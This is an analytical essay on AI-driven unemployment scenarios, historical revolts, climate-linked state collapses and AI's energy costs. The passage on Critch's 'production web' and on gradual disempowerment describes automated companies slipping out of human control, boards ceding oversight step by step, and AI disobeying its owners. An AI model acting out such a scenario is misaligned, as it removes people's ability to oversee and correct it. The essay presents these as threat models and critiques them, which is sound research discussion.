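In the scenario, AI works very well. A company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. Other companies do the same, and the people they lay off spend less. Falling sales push companies to automate further, so the recession does not slow AI spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and thousands like her push down other drivers' wages.

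The damage is large because the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending. Citrini estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 or 4 per cent. Software companies then default on loans that life insurers have helped to fund. By the end of the scenario, investors have begun to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even careful borrowers had counted on keeping their salaries for thirty years.

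Shares in software and financial companies fell in the week after publication. A senior White House economist called the scenario "science fiction" (Claims Journal, 2026), and most economists who replied also thought it very unlikely.

Citrini imagines "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches consumers. The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If workers' share of national income fell from 56 to 46 per cent, the owners of capital would receive those ten points and spend or invest them. He is right that output cannot boom while all spending collapses. But the same accounting holds in a recession, when output and spending fall together, and in Citrini's scenario GDP is shrinking by 2027.

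The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) argues that computing power limits how fast companies could replace people. Replacing most office workers would take far more of it than exists, and rising demand would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. Citadel also doubts that a democratic government would let job losses cause a slump without spending money to stop it. As evidence that no crisis was near, it cited data, now ten months old, showing an 11 per cent annual rise in job postings for software engineers and steady daily use of AI at work.

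Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that rapid progress would give people remarkable new things to buy, though that helps only those who still have money. The blogger Noah Smith complains in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that Citrini has no explicit model of the economy. He sees two vaguely plausible ways an AI boom could cause a crash, but considers both unlikely and thinks governments know how to respond.

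Albrecht's reasons for expecting people to keep working are harder to apply to AGI. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care work. In the time AI takes to do an hour of a person's care work, it could do ten hours of a person's coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This argument depends on AI being scarce. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) considers an economy in which machines can do any job and companies can keep building more of them. The cost of a machine then sets the wage. If a robot can provide an hour of care for $3, few employers will pay a person $20, so comparative advantage can leave people with work that pays too little to live on.

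Economists as a profession are more worried about the long run than the replies to Citrini suggest. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a statement by economists that listed large-scale job displacement among the possible risks of AI and major gains in living standards among the possible benefits.

Wages could also stagnate for decades without a crash. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", economist Robert Allen's name for the period around 1800 when British output per head grew but wages did not. In Turchin's index, a long boom without wage growth raises mass discontent more than a slump in which wages and output fall together.

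### When machines led to riots

Near the end of that pause, in August 1830, farm workers in Kent began to smash threshing machines. Threshing grain by hand had been their main source of winter income. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, with about 3,000 incidents in two years and threatening letters from an imaginary "Captain Swing".

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines through newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment. About 26 per cent of parishes with such advertisements had riots, compared with about 14 per cent of those without. Farmers in troubled areas might have bought machines for reasons connected with the unrest, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat, a crop well suited to machine threshing.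 Parishes with good wheat soil had both more machines and more riots. Riots were rarer where workers could find other jobs nearby.

This is the best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause violence, but the violence did not come close to bringing down the British state. Courts tried nearly 2,000 people, hanged 19 and sent about 500 to Australia. Fear of further unrest helped reformers pass the Reform Act of 1832. The rioters were poor and scattered and had no national leaders, so Turchin would have expected them to fail.

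In modern democracies, workers who lose out to machines have mostly responded by voting. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that in elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people whose background made them more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have chosen Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect would have been enough to change the result.

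These studies mainly cover manual workers. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found, by contrast, that computers raised the pay of people with moderate or high levels of education, who then voted more often and gave more support to the governing Conservatives. New technology has therefore helped to keep educated people loyal. If AI lowers their pay instead, governments could lose some of their most dependable supporters, which makes Turchin's argument stronger than the evidence on robots alone would.

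### Whether revolt can bring down a rich state

Revolts led by frustrated graduates have toppled governments. In 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a rule that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for the descendants of veterans, and the prime minister fled the country within weeks. But Bangladesh is poor, as were most of the countries in the Arab Spring. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell once its income per head had passed Argentina's 1975 level, and the United States is now several times richer than that.

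In May 1968, France came nearer to revolution than any other rich democracy has since the Second World War. The number of students had more than doubled in eight years. Their protests set off a strike by at least seven million workers, and President de Gaulle secretly flew to Germany to consult his generals. He then called an election and won by a landslide.

Greece is a harder test of the theory because it had all the problems Turchin describes at once. Its economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013. Youth unemployment reached nearly 60 per cent, with many graduates among the jobless, and public debt exceeded 170 per cent of GDP. There were riots, and voters abandoned the parties that had governed for decades. But power changed hands through elections, and several hundred thousand people emigrated. Greece also had help from European lenders, who could never rescue the United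 States or China on the same scale.

The main exception is the American Civil War, which Turchin analyses in the 2013 article. The United States was already one of the world's richest countries in 1861, though far poorer than it is now. But established planters led the secession to defend slavery, and they had state governments and militias, which unemployed lawyers would lack.

An older population also makes revolt less likely. Henrik Urdal, in *A Clash of Generations?* (2006), found that countries where people aged 15 to 24 make up more than 35 per cent of adults have a much higher risk of armed conflict than countries with the age structure of the rich world. The median age is about 26 in Bangladesh, 39 in the United States and 40 in China. When a reader raised this point, Turchin agreed that America's most recent bulge of young adults had peaked in the late 2010s, but said that age was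 not the most important cause of instability.

Welfare gives people who lose their jobs an income they would risk by revolting. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Austerity and Anarchy* that when European governments cut spending between 1919 and the late 2000s, riots, demonstrations and assassinations became more common. Rich states can therefore probably prevent unrest by spending on welfare, provided they can still borrow or tax. Mass unemployment would be most dangerous in a country whose lenders were demanding spending cuts.

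The same reader, Peter Mott, objected that discontented people today have no revolutionary programme, no story of a better world that would justify risking prison or death. He quoted Goldstone, who conceded in a later edition of *Revolution and Rebellion* that he had understated the part ideas play in starting revolutions. Without a shared account of injustice and how to end it, people in distress tend to complain separately. The index includes distrust of the state but not belief in an alternative, which is a serious gap. But a programme can appear quickly. Hong Xiuquan failed China's civil-service examination four times, came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus, and from 1850 led the Taiping Rebellion, which promised to share out the land. At least 20 million people died, and the Qing dynasty survived but was much weaker.

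Frustrated graduates in the United States have so far found reformers to vote for. In *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, Turchin writes that Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York in 2025 owed much to people with degrees who earned barely enough to live on. If such people can keep gaining power through elections, AI is more likely to change who governs America than to break up the state.

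Chinese graduates cannot vote the Communist Party out of power. China's universities produced about one million graduates in 2000 and more than 12 million in 2025. About 3.7 million people qualified to sit the national civil-service examination for 2026, for some 38,000 posts. Most unemployed Chinese receive no unemployment insurance. An ageing population and an enormous police force help the party, and it has prevented any rival organisation from forming since it crushed the student movement of 1989. But if AI took away a large share of graduate jobs, the party would have to find work for the people affected, pay them or keep them under control.

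## Drought, climate and resource loss in the fall of past states

Before industrialisation, most people lived by farming, and a drought could take away their livelihoods in a single summer. It could also ruin their government, because a bad harvest usually cuts tax revenue by a larger percentage than it cuts the crop. A farmer who grows 100 sacks of grain might keep 20 for seed, eat 60 and pay 20 in tax. If drought reduces the harvest to 80 sacks, the farmer can't pay any tax without going hungry or giving up seed, which would make the next harvest smaller too.

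The government loses this revenue just as its costs rise. Food for its soldiers becomes more expensive, and hungry people migrate, spreading disease, while some join bandits or rebels. Neighbours may see a chance to invade. White, Collet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present* that violence often breaks out far from the original shock. In China between 1776 and 1851, droughts were centred on the north, but conflict clustered in thinly populated provinces such as Sichuan and Guangxi, which had taken in many poor migrants.

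Governments can make a shortage much worse. In the 1590s a severe drought and probably an outbreak of cattle plague depleted the livestock of Anatolia, now the Asian part of Turkey. The Ottoman government still demanded sheep from the villages, and according to *Modelling Climate and Societal Resilience in the Eastern Mediterranean*, this set off the Celâlî Rebellion, which lasted until 1610.

### The Hittites and the Late Bronze Age collapse

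The Hittite Empire controlled much of Anatolia and northern Syria and fought Egypt as an equal. Around 1200 BCE its central government and written records disappeared. The court seems to have left the capital, Hattusa, before anyone burnt it, although archaeologists long believed that attackers had destroyed the city.

In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of drought in juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Junipers grow thinner rings in dry years. The team measured rings from about 18 trees and treated the thinnest 6.25 per cent as probable years of serious harvest failure, because modern rainfall near Gordion drops below the minimum for growing cereals about that often. Three such years came in a row in 1198–1196 BCE, give or take three years, the only such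 run between 1270 and 1135.

Carbon from four of the trees supports this finding. In dry weather, leaves close their pores to save water, which raises the proportion of the heavier isotope carbon-13 in the wood. That proportion rose during the thirteenth century BCE and spiked around 1195.

Farmers in dry country expect droughts and usually store enough to survive one bad year. But a second and third bad year in a row can use up the stores and the seed. The Hittite heartland was also far from the sea, and nobody could haul grain in bulk that far overland. Ancient texts contain hints that neighbours, including the port of Ugarit, held back shipments.

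Manning and colleagues say they cannot establish direct causation, but conclude that the drought contributed to the empire's fall and was not its only cause. An Egyptian inscription that lists the Hittites among the fallen dates from about 1188 or 1177 BCE, so the end may have come ten or twenty years after the drought. The tree rings also record an equally long drought in 1494–1492 BCE, but the Hittite kingdom lasted almost three more centuries. By the 1190s it was a much larger state with rival centres of power, and it had cleared so much land around Hattusa that the soil was eroding.

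Other states fell at about the same time. In *1177 B.C.* (2014), the archaeologist Eric Cline describes a network of kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean that relied on one another for copper, tin and grain. Within a few decades, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece and the city of Ugarit were in ruins. Cline blames a combination of drought, famine, earthquakes, invaders and broken trade routes. But Egypt and the Phoenician ports survived. Egypt drew its water from the Nile, which depends on rain in East Africa, and the Phoenicians could import food by sea. White and colleagues also urge caution about the region as a whole, because the dates of the climate shifts and of the destruction vary from place to place.

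### Cold, drought, silver and taxes in Ming China

The evidence of drought is even better for the Ming dynasty, which lost Beijing to rebels in 1644. For *Coupled Pacific Rim megadroughts contributed to the fall of the Ming Dynasty's capital*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) took cores from 91 pines within 100 kilometres of the city. The rings account for about 42 per cent of the variation in modern rainfall, so estimates for single years are rough, but long droughts stand out.

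| Period | Average yearly rainfall near Beijing | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1550–2022 | 508 mm | |
| 1576–93 | 414 mm | Epidemics and hardship; the dynasty survived |
| 1628–44 | 400 mm | Famine, rebellion and the fall of Beijing |

During both droughts, the northern limit of land wet enough for several main grain crops moved 200 to 300 kilometres south. As a result, the garrisons along the Great Wall could no longer feed themselves from their own farms, and the government had to pay to bring in grain. Rodents moved with the changing grassland and may have helped spread epidemics. The second drought coincided with exceptionally cold summers, and more than 20 million people died in northern China.

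The first drought lasted as long and was nearly as dry, yet the Ming survived it by half a century. The state's finances worsened between the two droughts. In the early 1580s a reforming minister, Zhang Juzheng, had left the treasury with large reserves. By 1628 the state had spent these on wars, and from 1618 the court had been adding surtaxes to pay for fighting the Manchus. It also cut costs by closing courier stations. One of the couriers who lost his job, Li Zicheng, later led the army that took Beijing.

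Taxes were harder to bear because the government collected most of them in silver, which China imported from Japan and Spanish America. Peasants had to sell grain to get the silver, so a family whose crop had failed had nothing to sell but still owed the tax. Some historians argue that the large inflow of silver pushed up food prices. Others argue that imports fell around 1640, which made silver scarce and taxes heavier.

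In *The Price of Collapse* (2023), the historian Timothy Brook rejects the first of these theories. He traced grain prices through local records and found that cold and drought drove them to crippling levels. He could detect abundant silver raising prices only in "the luxury market", in a passage quoted by the Asian Review of Books. This finding bears less on the theory that silver ran short.

Lynn Struve (2024), in a review of Brook's *The Price of Collapse*, accepts that cold and drought were major contributors but thinks Brook neglects armies and taxes. Peasants also left fields untilled because of tax demands, conscription and looting. The Ming's enemies fought under the same weather and kept winning, and most of the soldiers who conquered China for the Manchus had once served the Ming. Struve argues that drought could explain the defeat only if it hurt the Ming more than it hurt their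 rivals.

Drought probably helped the rebels in the north, because government troops needed regular supplies while famine gave the rebels a steady stream of recruits. Li Zicheng's rebel army had almost ceased to exist in 1638, and he rebuilt it among the starving people of Henan province. Drought therefore helps to explain how the Ming lost Beijing, but it explains much less about why the wet south also fell to the Manchus over the next two decades.

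### Persia grew in a drought and fell in the rain

The Sasanian Empire ruled Persia and Mesopotamia from 224 to 651 CE, and several scholars have blamed climate for its fall. *Navigating polycrisis*, the study of 169 past crises, lists it among severe crises under climatic stress. *The Climatic Resilience of the Sasanian Empire* (Jacobson, Gascoigne and Fleitmann, 2025) compares nine records of past moisture from caves, lakes and a peat bog with evidence from pollen, settlements and written history. The empire's second great period of growth, from 498 to 622, included the driest years of its rule. When the empire began to collapse in the 620s, most of the records show the climate getting wetter.

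Jacobson and colleagues credit varied farming and well-managed irrigation for the Sasanians' resilience to drought. The Sasanians built many qanats, gently sloping tunnels that carry groundwater from the hills to the plains. Little of the water evaporates, the flow hardly changes between wet and dry years, and a small workforce can maintain the system. The kingdom of Himyar in Yemen, which relied on dams and terraces above ground, declined sharply in the same drought.

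War and politics explain the Sasanian Empire's fall better. A Byzantine counter-offensive exhausted it, plague killed a king in 628, and eleven rulers took the throne in four years. Arab armies then conquered the weakened empire.

The case against a climate-driven fall is stronger than the case for qanats. Lower Mesopotamia was a rich source of taxes, and the one detailed climate record from nearby shows no drying before about 540. The region may simply have escaped the worst of the drought. It also relied mainly on river canals, while most qanats were on the Iranian plateau. The same record shows slightly drier conditions from 620 to 680, so drought could have done some local harm near the empire's end. Archaeologists can date many settlements only to the Sasanian period, which lasted four centuries, so it is hard to know when farming grew or shrank.

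### Why similar shocks had different outcomes

*Navigating polycrisis* attributes such differences mainly to a society's condition when a shock hits. In the eighteenth century, China's Qing dynasty fed people from state granaries after bad harvests. By the nineteenth century, corruption and neglect had ruined the granaries, farmland was short, and similar droughts and famines came with far more violence. The Ottoman Empire kept its irrigation and relief systems going, put down rebels and survived, even though some areas lost half or more of their population between the 1580s and the 1630s.

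Residents left Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, during a period of drought in the ninth century. Some moved to even drier places in the same valley, so they were probably not fleeing the lack of rain. The city's elite houses had been getting larger, and growing inequality may have driven people away.

Even sorting past crises into those with and without climate stress is difficult. *Navigating polycrisis* lists the fall of the Tang dynasty in 907 as a crisis without a major environmental cause. But *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty* finds that northern China had repeated floods and long droughts at the time, and that a switch from hardy millet to wheat and rice made their effects worse. Two of the best-known examples in *Navigating polycrisis* are now in dispute, since the Sasanian case has shifted in the opposite direction.

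Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, argue that research on climate and history has many biases and often ignores how climate varied from place to place. Many scholars infer that a drought caused a crisis because the two happened at about the same time, without showing how it did so.

The Hittite tree rings show how easily a drought can match the date of a collapse. Between 1270 and 1135 BCE, two or more years from the driest fifth came in a row six times, about once every 22 years, so a scholar could find such a dry spell shortly before almost any event. Three-year droughts of the most severe kind occurred only three times in 700 years. If the empire had fallen at a random date, the chance of one in the previous twenty years would have been about 9 per cent. This makes the match with the severe drought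 much more meaningful, but scholars have searched for droughts before many collapses, and some will match by luck.

Degroot's *Little Ice Age Lessons* describes a test of the usual assumption that bad weather raises food prices. The team compared climate records with staple crop prices in China, India and several parts of Europe. Temperature had no detectable effect, and rainfall mattered only in a few extreme years. The team left this analysis out of the published article, and some members doubted that prices were a good guide to harvests. But the result fits the Ming case, where the worst price rises came during an exceptional drought. Trade between regions may also have reduced the effect of local harvest failures. The Dutch Republic, with its large merchant fleet, prospered during some of the coldest decades of the seventeenth century.

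### Easter Island and the idea of ecological suicide

A society can also destroy the resources it lives on. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) made Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, the most famous example. In Diamond's account, the islanders felled their forest for farmland, canoes and the transport of giant statues. The soil then eroded, and with no wood for canoes the islanders could not fish far out at sea or leave. Famine, war and cannibalism followed, and the population crashed in the 1600s. Diamond also described societies that saved themselves, including Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which protected and replanted its forests.

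Rapa Nui (Easter Island) certainly lost its trees, probably in part because rats ate the palm nuts. A population crash in the 1600s is far more doubtful. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived before the disasters of the 1860s. A population crash leaves survivors' descendants with less varied DNA, in patterns that reveal roughly when it happened. The genomes indicated a small founding population in about the thirteenth century and steady growth afterwards. When the team simulated a crash in the 1600s that killed at least half the islanders, the results did not match the genomes.

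The genomes cannot rule out a smaller decline or show how much the islanders damaged their environment. But radiocarbon dates also suggest that there was no collapse before Europeans arrived. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* had too few dates to measure the effect of deforestation, but none of its models supported such a collapse. The documented crash came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took a third of the people and smallpox reduced those who remained to about 110.

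*Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* (Peñuelas and Nogué, 2023) still includes Easter Island among the past collapses it presents as warnings for the modern world. One of the two studies it cites for Easter Island is the radiocarbon study that found no collapse.

### What carries over to rich states

Farming produces about 1 per cent of output in the United States and 7 per cent in China. If a drought destroyed a third of the harvest, the direct loss would be about 0.3 per cent of American output, compared with more than a quarter of output in a society where farming made up 80 per cent. Governments now raise most of their revenue from sources other than farming, so a failed harvest no longer empties the treasury. In the 1930s drought and dust storms drove about 2.5 million people from the American Great Plains without threatening the federal government, even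 during the Depression.

These percentages understate how much people need food, and prices can rise steeply when it runs short. But rich states can import more food than the Hittites could, and China holds very large reserves. Suppliers can still refuse to sell, as Ugarit may have done. Russia banned wheat exports after a drought in 2010, and world prices jumped. Such bans hurt poor importers most, while a rich country can usually outbid them unless war closes the sea routes.

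White and colleagues report that climate shocks are most likely to lead to violence where people depend on farming, the state is weak, the government excludes some ethnic groups, or there has been recent fighting. The first two conditions apply much less to the United States and China than to any of the empires above. Drought is more likely to affect them through neighbours in crisis, migration and the cost of repeated disasters than through hunger at home.

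Global warming will not pass while emissions continue, unlike the climate stress that the Ming and the Ottomans faced. Rain returned to northern China soon after the Ming fell, and the Ottomans held out until conditions improved. AI's demand for electricity may add to emissions, and Peñuelas and Nogué argue that warming could overwhelm societies' ability to adapt. A state can survive a three-year drought on stored grain, but a permanent change in climate would force it to move crops, water supplies and eventually some of its cities.

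## AI-driven growth that ignores its costs

Smoke from burning coal harms many people who had no say in the decision to burn it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. AI already has externalities, including the emissions of the power stations that supply data centres. Some researchers fear that automated companies could one day cause far greater harm, and that governments would have less and less reason to stop them.

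### Why competitors leave costs unpaid

Suppose ten factories take water from the same lake and dump their waste back into it. Each factory's waste does $3 million of damage a year, shared equally among all ten, and a filter costs $1 million a year. A factory that installs a filter pays $1 million and saves itself only $300,000, so none does, and each loses $3 million a year. If all ten installed filters, each would pay only $1 million. If the damage fell on villagers instead, the factories would have no selfish reason to filter.

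A government can solve this by requiring filters. But governments compete too, and a factory owner may threaten to move to a country with looser rules. Externalities are therefore hardest to control when the harm crosses borders, as it does with carbon dioxide.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies into six classes, according to who made the system and what they intended. Two of them closely resemble the lake. In "willful indifference", a company knows or suspects that it is causing harm, such as pollution or misinformation, but carries on because the business is profitable. In one hypothetical example, a company's staff persuade an outside body to audit its software, but the auditors cannot understand the system well enough to prove anything, and no law requires the company to make it understandable.

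In "diffusion of responsibility", many systems cause harm together and nobody is clearly to blame. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People reversed most of the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible as automated systems become faster and more common.

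Competition may also push AI into work where mistakes have serious consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in critical work and give it wider permissions.

### Critch's web of automated companies

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives the most detailed story of where this could lead. The story begins with software that helps managers make decisions so well that they soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that keep people in charge respond more slowly and charge more, so they automate too or go out of business.

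Automated companies then find it quicker to deal with one another than with companies run by people. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to supply each other with everything they need. Critch calls this network the "production web", and it can keep going without human workers or customers.

For years, almost everyone benefits. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payouts. The low prices make the companies hard to challenge in court, because courts applying American competition law mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. Regulators also face too many transactions to follow. Countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

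By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on those companies for food and power, so shutting the companies down could mean famine or civil war. The companies no longer need human customers, so they have no business reason to protect farmland, drinking water or even oxygen, and they gradually use these up.

Critch tells the story in several ways. In one, companies automate engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate rather than lose business to digital currencies. Every version ends the same way because companies are under pressure to produce more cheaply than their competitors. Making one company behave well would achieve little if its rivals took its place. Critch therefore favours agreements and institutions that reduce the pressure on all companies at once.

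### Owners, courts and voters

One difficulty with this story is that companies have owners, who also need food and clean air. If automated managers did what shareholders wanted, they would stop polluting the water supply as well as pay dividends. If they ignored shareholders, the main problem would be AI that disobeys its owners, and competition would only make that worse. Critch replies that boards might give up control in small steps. Each meeting to check on the software slows the company down, so directors hold fewer meetings, even though they want other boards to hold more.

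However, a company can look after people without falling far behind its competitors. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their returns, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and lives on the rest. By the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, that group's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so its share of total wealth has fallen by less than a third. Competition would force owners to neglect human needs only if meeting those needs cost far more than this, or if rivals could seize their property.

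Automated companies would also still need courts to enforce contracts, legal title to land, and connections to the power grid, and a government can withdraw all of these. In 2021 China cracked down on bitcoin mining, an industry of largely automated computers that used a great deal of electricity. According to researchers at Cambridge, China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half that April to almost nothing in July.

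The aftermath gives Critch some support, because a determined state could shut down most of an automated industry but could not control where it went. Many miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, where the extra demand contributed to power shortages, and secret mining brought China's share back to about a fifth within months.

Governments have a mixed record on externalities. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and by 1987 countries had agreed a treaty to limit them. A few large chemical companies made most of those gases and were able to develop substitutes. By contrast, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. AI currently depends on a small number of chipmakers and very large data centres, which makes it more like the ozone case. But if a harmful change took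 two years, a treaty that took thirteen, as the ozone treaty did, would come too late.

Critch and Russell present the production web as fiction, and it is more useful as a warning about competition than as a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the remaining steps. There is good evidence that competition makes companies automate and that industries resist regulation, but almost none that companies could supply all their own needs without people, or that every government would fail to act as its citizens ran short of water.

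### When a state no longer needs its people

Shareholders could protect themselves, but the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of household-held shares. Everyone else would depend mainly on the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them.

A government needs people to work, pay taxes and fight, so it has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and give them some say in how they are governed. Britain, for example, gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

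If AI did most of the work, the government could tax AI companies instead of workers. If AI also ran the police and the army, strikes, protests and mutinies would be much less effective. Elections might continue, but politicians would face weaker consequences for ignoring the results. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which relies on income from oil or another resource and so depends less on its citizens.

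Data centres could also outbid people for electricity, land and raw materials. If a data centre can earn a dollar from a unit of electricity and a family can afford to pay only 30 cents for it, the power company will prefer to sell to the data centre. Kulveit and colleagues think people could struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy, even while entertainment and other products of cheap AI labour became abundant.

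The usual remedy would be to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer relied on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this fix moves the danger from the economy into politics. Alaska has some experience of this problem with the yearly dividend it has paid residents since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment is very popular, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016 when the state ran short of money.

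The comparison with oil states is weaker than it appears. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Kuwait's rulers depend little on taxes, yet they give citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers.

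But all of these governments needed human police, soldiers and officials, so we cannot infer from them how a state that didn't would behave. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain. Before they lose their power, voters could also use it to secure ownership of AI companies or constitutional rights to income.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the result would be closer to Kemp's "Silicon Goliath" than to the fall of a great power.

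### What AI costs today

AI's present demands are much smaller than these scenarios might suggest. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026). AI's own share is smaller, because the data-centre figure includes centres that do other work, such as storing photographs or streaming films.

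| What data centres use or emit | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World electricity, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% |
| World electricity, 2030 (forecast) | 950 TWh | About 3% |
| American electricity, 2024 | About 180 TWh | Just over 4% |
| Chinese electricity, 2024 | About 100 TWh | About 1% |
| World carbon dioxide, mid-2020s | About 180 million tonnes | 0.4% |
| World water, mid-2020s | About 560 billion litres | About 0.01% |

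The national and water figures are based on the agency's earlier report, *Energy and AI* (2025). The water total includes water that evaporates at power stations. The table shows this total as a share of all the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and wells, much of which flows back. As a share of only the water that doesn't flow back, it might be twice as large, but still tiny.

Data centres' emissions are growing faster than the agency first expected. In April 2025 it forecast that their electricity use would produce 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, compared with world emissions of 41.6 billion tonnes in 2024 (The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025)). A year later it raised the forecast to about 350 million tonnes, which is still less than 1 per cent of the 2024 world total. The forecast excludes emissions from making chips and constructing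 buildings.

The local burden can be far heavier. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity use rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that developers in Britain have proposed 140 data centres that could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand. They will probably never build many of these, since companies often apply in several places at once. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon.

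AI servers also strain grids because their demand is concentrated and changes suddenly. By 2027 a rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The IEA reports that the load can swing by more than half within a second. In July 2024 a power-line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own power supplies at once. Demand on the grid fell by 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage under control.

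Other customers may pay for data centres' extra demand. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to secure enough power stations for the years ahead. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost for 2025–26. The IEA notes that data centres can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because fixed costs are spread over more sales. The effect on other customers depends largely on whether regulators make data-centre companies pay for the new lines and power stations they need.

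Public opposition is already limiting the industry. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks, some of which delay projects for years. Local opposition and shortages are slowing AI's growth well before it uses a dangerous share of a large country's resources, the opposite of what happens in Critch's story.

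### Savings and the rebound effect

AI can also reduce energy use by running factories, buildings and grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy the world's consumers use. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. But companies would first have to overcome shortages of data and skilled staff, so the actual savings will probably be smaller.

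AI might cut emissions further through scientific research. *Green and intelligent* (Nicholas Stern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could reduce yearly emissions from power generation, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035, at least nine times what the IEA expects data centres to emit. Much of the reduction would come from better and cheaper substitutes, such as plant-based proteins, and would happen only if people bought them and governments encouraged the change.

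Savings also tend to shrink because of the rebound effect. When something takes less energy, it becomes cheaper to use, so people use more of it. If AI cut the fuel cars use per kilometre by 20 per cent and people then drove 10 per cent further, fuel use would fall by 12 per cent instead of 20. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that the rebound could exceed the saving. More efficient steam engines had made coal power worth using in many more industries, and Britain burned more coal than ever.

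AI appears to be following Jevons's pattern. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least 90 per cent a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If each task took a tenth of the energy, those data centres did about fifteen times as much work. Much of the growth comes from video and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

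A rebound could also spread through the whole economy. The IEA estimates that extra growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. AI might save about as much energy, so it is unclear whether it would raise or lower demand overall. The agency expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

### Growth fast enough to heat the planet

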